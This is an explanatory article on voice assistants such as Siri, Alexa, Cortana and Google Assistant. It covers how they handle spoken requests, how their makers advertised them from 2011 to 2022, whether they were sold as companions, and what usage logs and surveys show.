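# Voice assistants marketed as friendly companions, and the later promises of AI companions

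## What a voice assistant is and what a companion would be

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests and carries out tasks. The best known are Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana. From 2011, their makers sold them as characters, with jokes, a personality and usually a name, but people mostly used them to check the weather, play music and set timers. Companies now promote newer AI systems as friends and confidants, so this section explains what an assistant does with a spoken request and what else a companion would have to do.

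The idea is older than the products. In 1987 Apple made *Knowledge Navigator*, a short concept film in which a professor talks to a bow-tied man on the screen of a tablet computer. The man on the screen goes through the professor's messages and appointments, finds research papers and places calls. No such machine existed. The products came much later:

- October 2011: Apple releases Siri on the iPhone.
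- 2014: Microsoft launches Cortana, and Amazon introduces Alexa with its Echo speaker.
- 2016: Google launches Google Assistant.
- February 2025: Amazon announces Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt around large language models, which compose their own replies.
- 14 September 2026: Apple begins releasing Siri AI, its own rebuilt assistant, as a test version in English. More languages follow on 26 October.

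Cortana and Alexa launched in 2014, but published dates vary. *To believe in Siri* (Natale, 2020) dates Cortana to 2013, and *Like Having a Really bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016), an interview study, dates both assistants to 2015. Engadget (2014) was already describing Cortana in June 2014, and Fortune (2024) places Alexa's debut three years after Siri's. The 2015 dates probably reflect wider releases.

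### Telling an assistant from a companion

Luger and Sellen, both at Microsoft Research, needed to say what kind of thing they were studying. They turned to Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist who in 2010 had sorted talking programs by what they are for. A conversational agent, in Wilks's sense, exists to carry out tasks. A chatbot has no memory or knowledge and imitates conversation. A digital companion has no central or overriding task, knows things about its user and keeps up an exchange over a long period, so that it can lay the foundations of a relationship. (Many researchers use "conversational agent" more loosely, for any program that people use by talking or typing in ordinary language, and the term has that wider sense from here on.)

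Under this scheme, Siri and its rivals were task software. Luger and Sellen accepted that such products might be intended as companions, but judged that their abilities fell some way short. They also recognized that designers might still give an assistant a companion's manner to help it do its job better, make it more compelling, or win the user's trust. A warm tone is therefore weak evidence that a product is a companion.

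Wilks's description turns fairly easily into things one can check:

1. Memory of the person. Does the product keep what it learns about its user and use it weeks later, where it matters?
2. Open-ended conversation. Can the user raise any subject, follow it with anything, and get replies that build on what came before?
3. Starting a conversation unasked. Does the product ever open an exchange just to have one?
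4. No task to finish. Is the exchange itself the point, or is it over once the software has done something?

The test about starting a conversation comes more from Natale, a media scholar, than from Wilks. Natale contrasts the assistants with Replika, a chatbot app sold for companionship, which would send a message such as "Is everything OK?" after a couple of days without contact. Siri and Alexa stayed silent until someone addressed them.

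All four tests are matters of degree. A calendar alert also arrives unprompted, though it isn't conversation. An AI companion may well set timers too, since Wilks excludes only a task that everything else the companion does serves. A product could pass every test without doing its user any good, because the tests classify products and don't measure the value of the relationship.

### Setting a timer

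When someone asks a voice assistant built before 2023 to set a ten-minute timer, several programs under one name handle the request. Natale identifies three as crucial: one handles speech, one interprets and produces language, and one fetches information or triggers an action. Henry Cooke, a BBC developer whom Natale quotes, went as far as saying "there is not such a thing as Alexa".

Before any of these can run, the device has to detect its wake word. Apple has published the details for "Hey Siri". The microphone produces 16,000 samples a second. Software cuts them into frames of about a hundredth of a second and passes some twenty frames at a time, a fifth of a second of sound, to a small neural network. The network estimates how probable each of about twenty classes of speech sound is at that instant. A second step then checks whether the right sounds came in the right order, by keeping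 a running score:

F(i,t) = max{ s(i) + F(i,t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1,t−1) } + q(i,t)

Here q(i,t) is the network's score for the i-th sound of the phrase at time t, s(i) is a penalty for staying on that sound, and m(i−1) is a penalty for moving on from the previous one. The formula takes the better-scoring of these two routes, so F is the best total for any path through the phrase so far. If the total at the end of the phrase exceeds a threshold, the phone starts the rest of Siri. A near miss makes the detector more sensitive for a few seconds, in case the user tries again. Apple's servers then check the phrase again and can cancel the request if it was something else, such as "Hey Seriously".

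All that machinery only detects whether someone has addressed the phone. The older design could not start a conversation, because its language software did not run until the user had spoken.

Next, speech recognition turns the rest of the recording into text. In the design Apple describes, its servers do this and also interpret the text. Amazon's *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots*, a guide for outside developers who add functions to Alexa, gives the clearest account of interpretation. An intent is an action that fulfils a spoken request. For each intent, the developer lists sample utterances, the phrases people are likely to use, and marks the parts that vary as slots. Amazon's example is a trip planner, with slots for the two cities, the date and the mode of travel.

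A timer can work the same way, though Amazon's built-in one may not be designed exactly like this. The intent would be something like "set timer", with sample phrases such as "set a timer for" followed by a slot for the duration. The software matches the transcript to the intent and puts "ten minutes" in the slot. Amazon's *Slot Type Reference* explains that the slot's type determines how the system recognises and handles that detail, so the words become a quantity a clock can use. If the user had said only "set a timer", the assistant could have asked how long. Once the slot is filled, the timer starts and the assistant reads out a prepared sentence that includes the number.

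It works very well because the user wanted one of a known set of actions, and the software had to determine only a number.

### Having a bad day

Now the same person says "I had a bad day". The wake word works as before and the transcript is probably perfect. The problem is at the matching stage, because the sentence contains no request for action and has no slot to fill.

Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Declares That Voice Assistants Have Lost* quotes a New York Times passage that called Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant "command-and-control systems" that could handle a finite list of questions and requests. If a request matched nothing on the list, the assistant said it could not help. The list was also slow to grow, at least at Apple. Firstpost, in the same account, cites Burkey, an engineer who took on the job of improving Siri in 2014, as saying that its cumbersome design made new features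 time-consuming to add.

The other possibility is that a writer had anticipated the sentence and prepared a reply. In a 2018 essay for The Atlantic, Judith Shulevitz described telling Google Assistant "I'm lonely". It replied "I wish I had arms so I could give you a hug" and suggested a joke or some music. Amazon had given Alexa a reply for users who said they felt depressed, with a few sympathetic sentences, a suggestion to talk to a friend or a doctor, and the telephone number of a support organisation. *An Interactional Account of Empathy in Human-Machine Communication* (Concannon, Roberts and Tomalin, 2023) recorded how assistants responded, as late as February 2023, to a user who reported stress. Siri offered sympathy and some advice. Google Home described the user's state of mind and asked how it could help, which steers the user back towards giving a command.

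Concannon and colleagues also review research on how people do this with each other. In studies of doctors and patients, effective replies acknowledged the emotion or invited the patient to say more, for instance with a follow-up question. Less effective replies changed the subject. By that measure, the offer of a hug and then a joke is a mixed reply, because it acknowledges the feeling but then changes the subject.

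Older voice assistants more or less had to change the subject, because they could carry very little forward from one sentence to the next. If the user went on to say "it was my manager again", the assistant needed the previous sentence to understand it. Cortana could recognise a reference to something the user had just mentioned, but "that's as deep as she gets", as Engadget put it. Alexa's engineers worked on the same problem under the name "contextual carryover". They wanted a user to be able to ask about a team's match tonight and then ask when "their" next home game was. According to Pocket, Alexa couldn't take a follow-up question without a repeat of the wake word until spring 2018.

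The assistant also would not ask the next morning whether things had improved. The older products did keep some information about their users. Microsoft advertised that Cortana learned more about a person over time, but the purpose was to personalise recommendations, which it offered alongside reminders to buy milk and help with the commute.

### Who wrote the jokes

Professional writers wrote the prepared replies. CNN's *How Cortana got her corny jokes* (2015) describes a writers' room led by Jonathan Foster, a film and television writer, that included a novelist, an essayist, a poet, a playwright and several screenwriters. Google hired Emma Coats, a storyboard artist from Pixar. Deborah Harrison, Cortana's first writer, explains in Microsoft's *Building personalities for AI* that the early work was writing lines for alarms and calendars. Harrison found that even those lines needed a character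 behind them, because without one nobody could decide when the assistant should sound apologetic and when it should sound confident.

Then customers began asking Cortana what it thought about cheese, and whether there was a god. Microsoft called this "chitchat". In Microsoft's *What did we get ourselves into?*, Foster recounts how one team sorted the odd questions and passed them to the writers, who answered them and over the years gave Cortana make-believe feelings, opinions and hopes. Foster calls this "smoke and mirrors". The team grew from three people to thirty. Quartz's *Companies are hiring playwrights and poets to create meaningful AI* reports that Cortana at first declined to name a favourite film, but people kept asking, so the writers chose *Star Trek*. Some of Foster's writers worked on teaching an algorithm to talk in Cortana's style, so not every line was fixed text.

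This is why a joke could mislead people about how much Cortana understood. A person who makes a good joke about cheese has understood the question, knows something about cheese and has an idea of what the listener finds funny, so it is reasonable to expect sensible answers from that person on other subjects too. With Cortana, all of that understanding came from a writer who had seen the question in advance, and nobody might have written an answer to the next one. Natale makes the same point about Siri's witty reply to a question about its own intelligence, which looks clever but is "one of the least 'smart' things Siri can do", because someone at Apple typed it in.

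The mistake was easier to make because companies collected what users said and wrote replies to the most common questions, so the scripts were most extensive for the questions a curious new owner was likely to ask. Uneven technical progress also contributed. Natale observes that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on masses of data, had transformed speech recognition by 2020 but had barely improved conversation. An assistant could transcribe a sentence accurately and answer it in a steady, familiar voice with almost no ability to interpret it.

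In fairness to the writers, they never tried to pass the software off as human. Coats held that Google Assistant could speak like a person but "should never pretend to be one", and Harrison wanted no ambiguity about this. Natale agrees that users can tell the difference, but argues that the scripts led people to believe the assistants were more capable of acting by themselves than they were. Natale infers this from the assistants' design, not from measurements of what users believed, though Luger and Sellen's interviews did find that users expected far more than the systems could do.

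### What a language model changes

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Financial Times in early 2023 that the older assistants "were all dumb as a rock", Fortune (2023) reported. By then ChatGPT had shown an alternative, the large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. It composes its reply piece by piece, so developers don't have to anticipate each question. Stanford HAI's *How to Create Better Chatbot Conversations* (2021) describes an earlier research system, Chirpy Cardinal, that mixed scripted replies with generated ones at a time when real conversation with Siri or Alexa remained "a huge challenge".

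If a user says "I had a bad day" and then "it was my manager again", a language model can produce a reply that connects the two and asks what happened. That removes the main obstacle to open-ended conversation. The other tests depend on the rest of the product and how it is sold. A model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the product stores the material and supplies it again, and it sends no message until other software prompts it to. Whether there is a task to finish depends on what the company decides to sell. Because a model can produce fluent sympathy without a writer anticipating the user's sentence, such sympathy is an even poorer guide than the old jokes to what else a product can do.

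An assistant rebuilt on a language model still needs connections to the clock, the calendar and other functions, because composing text does not set a timer. In Siri AI, Apple (2026) pairs its language models with what it calls a system orchestrator, which draws on an index of the user's content and a set of app actions, both held on the device. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple also enlisted Google, whose Gemini models helped to train the new system. The release came after repeated delays. Apple admitted when it introduced the product that "there are times when you expect more from Siri", as MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Siri AI' at WWDC 2026* (2026) reports.

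Siri AI is better at conversation than its predecessor. Users can ask follow-up questions about almost any answer, and a separate app keeps past exchanges. Its memory is harder to classify. MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) describes someone asking what a relative suggested doing on a coming visit. Siri AI searches the messages, finds that the relative wanted to bake a family recipe, pulls the instructions from an old email and adds the ingredients to a grocery list. This is a useful form of personal knowledge, but it comes from searching records on request and serves a practical task. The closest Siri AI comes to starting a conversation is a suggestion that can appear on an Apple Watch to resume a recent one. In Apple's announcement, its head of software, Craig Federighi, described the purpose as helping users "find information and get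 things done throughout the day".

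## What the advertisements and executives promised, 2011 to 2022

Apple described the first Siri in almost the same words that Federighi used for Siri AI. In its press release for the iPhone 4S, Apple (2011) called Siri "an intelligent assistant that helps you get things done just by asking". This description fits badly with the idea that companies marketed voice assistants as friends.

An advertisement for an assistant can make claims about ability (Siri can find a restaurant), manner (Siri is polite, or funny, or talks the way a person does), and relationship (the assistant will be a friend or confidant to its user). Most advertisements mix the three, and a viewer may not notice the shift from one to another.

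### Apple's "humble personal assistant"

Apple's press release is almost entirely about what Siri could do. Apple said that Siri understood context, so asking about needing an umbrella would bring up the weather forecast, and that it could find "Mom" in an address book. Apple also said Siri would launch in beta, as unfinished software. At the launch event, Apple's marketing chief, Phil Schiller, spoke of an old dream of talking to technology so that "it'll do things for us", according to MacRumors' *Today Marks the 10th Anniversary of Apple Introducing the iPhone 4S* (2021). Another executive, Scott Forstall, then asked the phone "Who are you?" and it answered "I am a humble personal assistant", as Route Fifty's *Apple iPhone 4S gets smart, talks back* (2011) reports.

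Apple's website used warmer language. iClarified's *A Look at Siri Assistant for iPhone* (2011) reproduces the copy, which began "Talk to Siri as you would to a person". Apple's examples were a message to a wife about running late, a reminder to call the vet and a question about burger joints. The line "You're actually having a conversation with your iPhone" followed, above a list of twelve things to ask. Eleven were errands or look-ups, such as alarms, stocks and directions, and the twelfth was a question about Siri itself.

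In context, the line about talking as to a person is mostly advice on phrasing, since users didn't have to memorise commands. But Apple also wrote on the same feature page, quoted in MacRumors' *Siri Voice Recognition Arrives On the iPhone 4S* (2011), that Siri "knows what you mean, and even talks back". Anyone who took this literally would have expected to say a good deal more than twelve kinds of thing.

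The software's designers had been more careful. Tom Gruber, who led the design of the original Siri, had told a technical conference two years earlier that a virtual assistant is "task focused", though in *Siri* (2009) he also promised that it "gets to know you".

Siri's personality got a lot of attention anyway. Before the phone went on sale, *Siri gives iPhone 4S sass* (2011) described how Siri turned down marriage proposals, saying that a wedding would violate the phone's licence agreement. The Next Web (2011) thought the interesting thing about Siri was Apple's attempt to change how people feel about their devices: "For the first time, our phones are emoting to us".

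### Malkovich asks about life, and Scorsese about traffic

In April 2012 Apple began putting film stars in its Siri commercials, starting with Samuel L. Jackson and Zooey Deschanel. *Siri takes a star turn* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2012) described this as a change of strategy, from pitching Siri as a business tool to pitching it as "a quirky pal you can banter and have fun with". The phrase is the journalist's, not Apple's, but the next commercial supports the description.

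In one of Apple's early Siri commercials, the actor John Malkovich says one word, "Life". Siri recommends being nice to people, avoiding fat, reading a good book now and then, getting some walking in, and living in harmony with people of all creeds and nations. Malkovich calls this "pretty spectacular advice", says he has enjoyed the chat and tells Siri that it is eloquent. Siri replies, "That's nice of you to say." Malkovich doesn't ask Siri to run any errand. By the tests in the previous section, this commercial came closer to showing a companion than any of Apple's other early ones.

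The Malkovich advertisement also shows how little a prepared reply proves. MacRumors' *Apple Running New Celebrity iPhone 4S/Siri TV Ads Featuring John Malkovich* lists other answers that the same word could produce, including "42", a dictionary definition, "I give up" and "I find it odd that you would ask this of an inanimate object". Apple chose the one that sounds like wisdom, which comes almost word for word from the end of a Monty Python film, *The Meaning of Life*. Siri's second line would fit any compliment, so the exchange doesn't show that the software had kept track of its first line. Viewers liked the celebrity commercials, though that doesn't show they believed them. The tracking firm Ace Metrix scored the commercials above every other iPhone 4S advertisement released that year up to then.

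In an Apple commercial from July 2012, the film director Martin Scorsese asks Siri what his day looks like, moves one appointment to tomorrow and another to two o'clock in one request, asks where his friend Rick is, and checks the traffic downtown. MacRumors' *Apple Running New Celebrity Television Ad Featuring Martin Scorsese* gives the dialogue. When Scorsese asks whether Siri is serious, it answers that it is "not allowed to be frivolous". At the end he says "I like you Siri, you're going places", and Siri replies that it will try to remember that.

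The commercial presents Siri as friendly, but its main claim is about what Siri can do, and Apple exaggerated it. Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history* concludes that the commercial "seriously oversells Siri's skills", and recalls critics pointing out that Siri could not then provide live traffic reports. MacRumors' readers noticed a faint line of text on the screen, "Sequences shortened". Commercials normally cut out waits, but waiting is a large part of what makes talking to software unlike talking to a person, so the cuts made Siri seem more like a person, which was the quality Apple was selling. One reader called this "Borderline false advertising at best", and some buyers sued over similar complaints about Siri advertisements.

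### Microsoft's character from a video game

Microsoft named its assistant Cortana after a character in *Halo*, its series of science-fiction video games. In a blog post, Microsoft (2015) described the character as the "all-seeing, right-hand 'woman'" of the games' hero, and pointed readers to a comparison between her and the assistant on their phones. A *Halo* player would have known Cortana as a companion in the ordinary sense, one who accompanies the hero and talks more than he does, so the name suggested a relationship before the product had done anything.

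Inside Microsoft, the emphasis was different. Foster's essay for the company says that before the writers started, others had already decided that the project would have a personality, that the first voice would be female, and that the product's value would "center around assistance and productivity". Chitchat fell outside that purpose, so it was hard to justify spending money on it. It went ahead because an engineering team in Hyderabad volunteered to build it. This detail is more persuasive than most of what companies publish about their own products because it doesn't flatter Microsoft.

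In the interview for Microsoft, Harrison describes the character as "a loyal seasoned personal assistant". Cortana firmly refused users who flirted. Foster's first reason was that flirting had nothing to do with what the product was for, and the second was that it would invite bad behaviour. Harrison also doubted that seeming human kept people using an assistant, and thought they mainly cared whether it completed the task. CNN reported that Foster's favourite line was the answer to whether Cortana likes dogs, which starts with "I like good dogs" and turns into the baby talk people use on puppies.

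### Amazon's families

Amazon introduced the Echo in November 2014 with an online film more than three minutes long. According to afaqs!, an Indian advertising trade site, a father unpacks a black cylinder in front of the family, says it is for everyone and asks Alexa what it can do. Alexa lists music, answers to questions, news, weather and to-do lists. The family then ask for rock music, the height of Mount Everest and the date, and add wrapping paper to the shopping list. The Statesman, a student newspaper that found the whole thing creepy, reports that they also ask for jokes and the spelling of "cantaloupe".

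No one in the film confides in Alexa. Amazon's own caption was "always ready, connected, and fast. Just ask", which Uproxx's *The New Amazon Echo Promo Video Already Has A Parody* quoted a day after the film came out. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Echo is Siri for the entire house* (2014) described how the family "quickly learns to rely on Alexa". The film promises that Alexa will be useful, and suggests companionship only through its staging, in which a device with a woman's first name sits among parents and children and answers all of them.

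Amazon's first Super Bowl commercial, in 2016, used Alexa to embarrass celebrities. The actor Alec Baldwin asks how many championships the American football player Dan Marino has won, and Alexa answers zero. Marino asks how many Oscars Baldwin has won, and the answer is again zero. afaqs!'s *Viral Now* reports that the rapper Missy Elliott then has Alexa play her new song. The comedy depends on Alexa stating facts without tact while the people react with feeling.

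*Break Up*, a thirty-second commercial that followed, comes nearer to emotional support. A girl is upset about a breakup, and her father tries to comfort her. Platform Magazine's *A+ for Amazon* explains that he has Alexa turn on the sprinklers when the former boyfriend appears on the lawn. Alexa provides entertainment but does not comfort the girl itself. A trade article, *New Amazon Echo Commercial Shows How Alexa is Part of the Family*, concluded that Amazon was presenting the Echo as a family member. This is the writer's interpretation, not an Amazon slogan, and the article also says that the commercial positions the Echo as a tool.

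### Love and grief

In the most sentimental commercials, too, the assistant helps one person reach or remember another. Amazon's first advertisement for the Echo Spot, a small Echo with a screen, presents the device as a way for a grandmother to reach her family rather than as company for her. She is left alone with a cat after a family gathering, then a parcel arrives and she uses the device to video-call her family, according to Trend Hunter's *Amazon's 'Be Together More' Introduces the First Echo Spot Ad* (2018).

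In Google's advertisement *Loretta*, shown at the 2020 Super Bowl, a widower uses Google Assistant to save advice his wife gave him and to bring up memories of their life together. Turkington (2020), in *Voice Tech Zeitgeist*, judged that the assistant plays "a supportive companion and memorialist", whereas Alexa plays a servant in Amazon's commercial from the same night. Turkington worked for an agency that designs voice products, and so had some interest in seeing the technology as more than a servant.

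The word "companion" has some support here, because the assistant stores what the man tells it and gives it back when a friend might help, which is a form of memory. But the man is using the assistant to remember Loretta, not getting to know it, and Google never mentions the product's name in the film. Turkington partly concedes the point by describing the purpose as improving "the relationship we have with one another", which can include people who have died.

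Amazon released an advertisement with a similar story in January 2022. Two teenagers slow-dancing at a school prom turn into a couple in their seventies. When the song stops, the woman's memory of that evening fades. Her partner asks Alexa to play the song again, which is Alexa's only role in The Drum's (2022) account, and she remembers.

### What the scholars counted

The largest academic sample comes from a semiotic study of American smart speaker advertising, which examined what the words and images stand for. The researchers collected 121 commercials from YouTube, dated 2017 to 2021: 82 for Amazon's speakers, 35 for Google's and four for Apple's. They started from the marketing scholar Robert Kozinets's categories for the ways people think about technology. They adapted three that fitted the commercials: technology as progress, as productivity, and as self-expression and happiness. No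 commercial showed a fourth, resistance to technology. The researchers added another category, technology as human, because many commercials gave the speaker a body or a caring role, or put it at the centre of a family.

The researchers' main example of technology as human is *Alexa's Body*, a sixty-second commercial from the 2021 Super Bowl. A woman admires the round shape of a new Echo and imagines Alexa as the actor Michael B. Jordan, while her husband looks on unhappily. The researchers read Alexa here as a metaphor for the perfect lover, who offers an intimacy that a human partner cannot. No other advertisement from the period comes as close to showing a relationship with an assistant, and this one is meant as a joke. Jordan takes off his shirt, but the requests he carries out are ordinary. He dims the lights, adds bath oils to a shopping list and reads an audiobook aloud, all of which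 an Echo could do.

The study establishes that humanising was a regular theme, but not how common it was, because the researchers picked a few commercials to illustrate each category and did not report how many of the 121 belonged to each. They also left out product demonstrations, which presumably contained the plainest claims about timers and light bulbs, and their sample starts three years after the Echo's launch film.

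A much smaller project, *Alexa*, a master's research paper at Ryerson University in Toronto, examined how language, characters, voice and visual elements personify the assistant in four of Amazon's Super Bowl commercials. It starts from the premise that marketers have personified brands for decades because doing so improves attitudes towards them. On that view, a personality is an ordinary selling device, like the cartoon characters long used to sell breakfast cereal, and need not imply that the product is being sold as a friend.

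In *Google, Amazon, And Apple Don't Want You To Fear AI Anymore* (BuzzFeed News, 2018), a former Google employee observed that the big campaigns of early 2018 mostly avoided showing people talking with their devices. Google's commercials showed a series of chores under the slogan "Make Google do it". In Apple's film for its HomePod speaker, the singer FKA Twigs comes home exhausted and asks Siri to "play me something I'd like". The essay likens this exchange, the only one in the film, to one between old friends. More than three minutes of music and dancing follow. The essay attributes the general lack of conversation to the risk of reminding viewers of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That is a guess about motive, and a simpler possibility is that by 2018 people knew the conversations weren't very good.

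### How users help to make the character

Natale argues that an assistant's character can work even on people who know that Alexa is software. Companies supply a name, a consistent voice and some hints of temperament, and users fill in the rest from what they already associate with similar voices. Natale calls this "banal deception", an everyday kind that does not depend on anyone holding a false belief about what the assistant is. In this account, users don't have to decide whether they are talking to a machine or a person, and the assistants "require them just to talk."

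Natale argues that because a voice comes without a face or body, listeners have to imagine a source for it. They do this automatically, drawing on stereotypes about sex, class and race. Because the voice never changes, what they imagine stays fairly stable from day to day, which gives them the feeling of a continuing relationship. But it varies between users, because each contributes so much to it. Natale cites interviews by Andrea Guzman, a communication researcher, in which some people took the voice to be something in the phone and others heard it as the voice of the phone itself.

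Users also decide when the character appears. Alexa may answer "goodnight" with "sweet dreams", but if someone only asks for a morning alarm, it just sets the alarm.

It is hard to call this participation knowing. Users know they are talking to software, but many don't know why it has a reply ready, so they can play along without understanding how it responds. Natale accepts both points but doesn't measure how many users engage in this sort of imagining and how many only want a task done, such as turning off the lights.

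Natale also finds that each character suits its company's business. Siri is the most ironic, in keeping with Apple's image of creativity. It may answer a request for a haiku with a complaint that nobody asks what it would like to do. Alexa is docile, while Google avoided a personal name and presented its assistant as close to an all-knowing search engine.

### The female servant

Critics objected to that docility and to the voices that expressed it. Most assistants launched with a female voice as the default. Thao Phan, whose work Natale discusses, argues that Alexa suggests an idealised domestic servant, with the speech of an educated, native-speaking white woman. Real domestic service has mostly been nothing like that. Miriam Sweeney similarly argues that the voices carry a "default whiteness", which companies assume unless they indicate otherwise. Natale adds that Alexa's cheerful servant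 persona helps to keep Amazon's warehouse and delivery workers out of customers' minds. This interpretation may be right, but nobody seems to have checked whether Echo owners think about those workers less than other people do.

In Amazon's 2020 Super Bowl commercial, Ellen DeGeneres and Portia de Rossi wonder what people did before Alexa. The commercial then shows a maid, a jester and other servants taking orders. Turkington, though in the voice business, asked whether it was wise to teach children that assistants are there for subjugation, and whether it was fair to people named Alexa. The semiotic researchers also noticed an appeal to class in these commercials, which present a personal assistant, once a privilege of the rich, as something everybody can have.

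The complaint that assistants sounded female is separate from the complaint that they were servile, and companies did more about the first. Apple gave Siri a male voice in Britain from the beginning, and later let users choose. Google added male voices and began assigning a default at random. These changes did not alter the assistant's role, and even the Alexa played by Michael B. Jordan follows orders. Companies responded to the complaint about servility mainly by addressing children's manners. BuzzFeed News mentions a "Pretty Please" feature from Google and a children's Echo that rewarded the word "please".

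Whether companies were selling companions depends partly on whether they promised a friend or a servant. Friends have lives of their own and sometimes say no. Amazon's 2018 Super Bowl commercial, *Alexa Loses Her Voice*, portrays a helper with a will of its own as a nuisance. Celebrities stand in for the assistant and insult or unsettle the customers, until the real Alexa returns and everything works again.

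### What executives said at conferences

The plainest talk of companionship came from an Amazon executive on stage rather than from the company's commercials. In July 2018 Toni Reid, the vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo devices, told a Fortune technology conference that the company had been surprised by how often people said things "that didn't need an answer". McGirt (2018), in *Amazon's Echo Device Chief on the Risk of Alexa's Many Rewards*, reports that these included expressions of loneliness, frustration and romantic longing for Alexa. Amazon's writers worked on suitable responses, which Reid called "delighters". McGirt also writes that Reid had in mind a future assistant that would be friendly and know to cheer people up when they felt blue, though this is McGirt's summary and not a promise by Amazon.

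In June 2022, Alexa's head scientist, Rohit Prasad, played a video at Amazon's re:MARS conference in Las Vegas in which a child asks Alexa to have the child's grandmother finish reading *The Wizard of Oz*. Alexa then reads in an imitation of the grandmother's voice. The grandmother had recently died, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon demos Alexa reading 'The Wizard of Oz'* (2022). The system needed less than a minute of recorded speech to imitate a voice. Prasad said that people's "companionship relationship" with Alexa had surprised him, and that an assistant in such a role needed empathy and affect to win people's trust, The Washington Times (2022) reported. The screen behind him displayed "Human-like empathy", and he spoke of enabling "lasting personal relationships", The Daily Wire reported.

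Here Prasad, the person responsible for Alexa's science, explicitly claims that people have a relationship with Alexa. The claim is also ambiguous, because he used the companionship between people and Alexa to introduce a feature whose emotional force came from a dead relative, much as Google had used Loretta. The public disliked the feature, and Bloomberg's *Amazon's Alexa Impersonates Grandma, Creeping Out the Internet* (2022) collected reactions such as "Morbid" and "Monstrosity".

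Reid and Prasad both presented companionship as something customers had started and Amazon had noticed. That account suits Amazon, which chose the human name and hired the joke writers, but the timing gives it some support, since the 2014 launch film did not present Alexa as a companion. At another conference later in 2022, Prasad instead described an Alexa that would fade into the background and suggest turning down the thermostat. Web Summit's *Alexa's next AI trick will be to disappear* summarized the idea as AI that is there when needed and offline when not, which fits poorly with companionship. In an interview with Worth, Prasad described the aim as trying "to improve daily convenience".

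Amazon's *How to Interact with Alexa* sets rules for other companies that want to feature the assistant in their marketing. Alexa must not speak unprompted, because it can respond only after someone says a wake word. Marketers should use commands rather than questions, such as "find me a breakfast place" instead of "any breakfast places nearby?" Apple had used almost exactly that form of question to illustrate talking to Siri as to a person. Marketers may shorten Alexa's replies but not invent them, and must test each request three times on the device. They must not imply that Alexa knows everything about its user. A rule about volume says that actors should talk to the device as they would to a friend, without shouting or leaning in.

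A related guide, Amazon's *How to describe Alexa*, supplies approved wording about music, news, weather and smart home devices. Both guides are undated and bind partners, not Amazon's own advertising department, which plainly did invent replies for comic effect. Still, they record what Amazon thought a customer should be able to reproduce at home. Apple has kept its position for longer. As recently as June 2026, Federighi said that Siri is there to help and won't act as a romantic partner, in an interview quoted by Six Colors' *Siri won't be your AI girlfriend* (2026).

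### Were they sold as companions?

Mostly no. The table sets out, for eight of the commercials, what the assistant does and whose relationship the story is about.

| Commercial | What the assistant does | Relationship in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Siri with Malkovich, 2012 | Recites prepared advice | The actor and Siri, played for comedy |
| Siri with Scorsese, 2012 | Calendar, a friend's location, traffic | Banter with Siri between errands |
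| Echo launch film, 2014 | Music, facts, jokes, shopping list | Parents and children |
| *Break Up* | Entertains, turns on sprinklers | A father and daughter |
| *Be Together More*, 2018 | Places a video call | A grandmother and her family |
| *Loretta*, 2020 | Stores and retrieves memories | A man and his late wife |
| *Alexa's Body*, 2021 | Lights, shopping list, audiobook | A woman and an imagined lover |
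| Amazon's prom commercial, 2022 | Replays a song | An elderly couple |

The most common claims are about what the assistant can do. Every commercial except Malkovich's is built around something useful the assistant does, as are Apple's launch material and Amazon's approved descriptions. Claims about the assistants' manner, made through their voices, names and jokes, are nearly as common. Claims about a relationship with the assistant itself are rare in the advertising and always comic. Such claims are serious only in the conference talks, which few buyers would have heard. If anything, this selection exaggerates how common claims of companionship were, because it favours famous and emotional commercials and omits the many short ones about ordering pizza.

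"Useful helper with a friendly manner" is a fairer description of what companies sold than "companion". The advertisers can still be accused of overselling, because they advertised an ability to hold a conversation. Apple told people in 2011 that they were having a conversation with their phones, and its advertising the following year showed Malkovich enjoying a chat with his. In 2017 Amazon began offering university teams a million dollars for a program that could talk sensibly with a person about popular topics for twenty minutes. BuzzFeed News reported in 2018 that nobody had won it yet.

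## What usage figures and surveys show people did with assistants

Companies advertised assistants that could hold a conversation, but owners mostly gave them one instruction at a time. The most detailed evidence comes from the logs that the products themselves keep. Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie (2024), in *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions*, analysed 627,978 entries from the Google Assistant histories of 173 people, dating from 2021 to 2023. They treated a session as over once 15 minutes had passed without activity. By that definition, 55% of sessions contained a single entry and only 14% contained four or more. Among sessions with more than one entry, the average length was 37 seconds. (Some entries are only an alarm ringing or a notification arriving, so the count isn't purely of people talking.)

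### What people asked for

About 393,000 of the entries were things people said to the assistant, which the researchers sorted by subject using a language model. Of these, 26.5% were commands to control lights and other household devices, 19.6% were requests to play something, and 17.0% were sound commands such as "stop" or a change of volume. Alarms and timers made up 5.6%, and weather and factual questions made up 5.4% each. A general class that included greetings and requests for jokes made up 4.9%.

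The researchers also looked for conversations, by which they meant only searches that developed as they went along. They read 70 sessions in which the assistant had answered from web pages at least five times. In 57 of them, the user's questions built on what the user had just learned. Only 26 of the 173 people produced those 70 sessions, and five people produced more than half. The longest session in the collection lasted almost three hours and consisted largely of games.

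Earlier logs look similar. A 2019 study led by Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan, in which Mozilla took part, gathered 193,665 commands from 82 Alexa users and 65,499 from 88 Google Home users between 2015 and 2017. The three largest categories on both products were music, hands-free search and control of household devices. Alexa users gave an average of 18 commands on each day they used it. Google Home users averaged 23, but the median was 10, so some very busy days pulled the average up.

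Frank Bentley and colleagues had reported much the same in 2018, but their study is not separate evidence, because it has the same number of Google Home users and commands as Ammari's. The newer logs from Trippas and colleagues are a better check. They compared their results with Bentley's and found that audio made up 40% of requests in both, with weather and alarms at around 6% each, so several years of product updates had hardly changed the mix.

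The logs probably understate how often people confided in an assistant, and there is no way to tell by how much. Ammari's participants removed personal information before handing over their histories, and Trippas's had to review theirs and could leave out anything they liked. People may well have been more likely to delete a conversation about a divorce than a request for a kitchen timer.

### The same list in surveys

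The same habit can produce very different numbers in logs, which record each request, than in surveys, which measure how many people have the habit. Someone who switches the lights on and off by voice adds several commands a day to a log but is only one person in a survey. The polling firm YouGov has published figures for Britain and, in 2025, for the United States.

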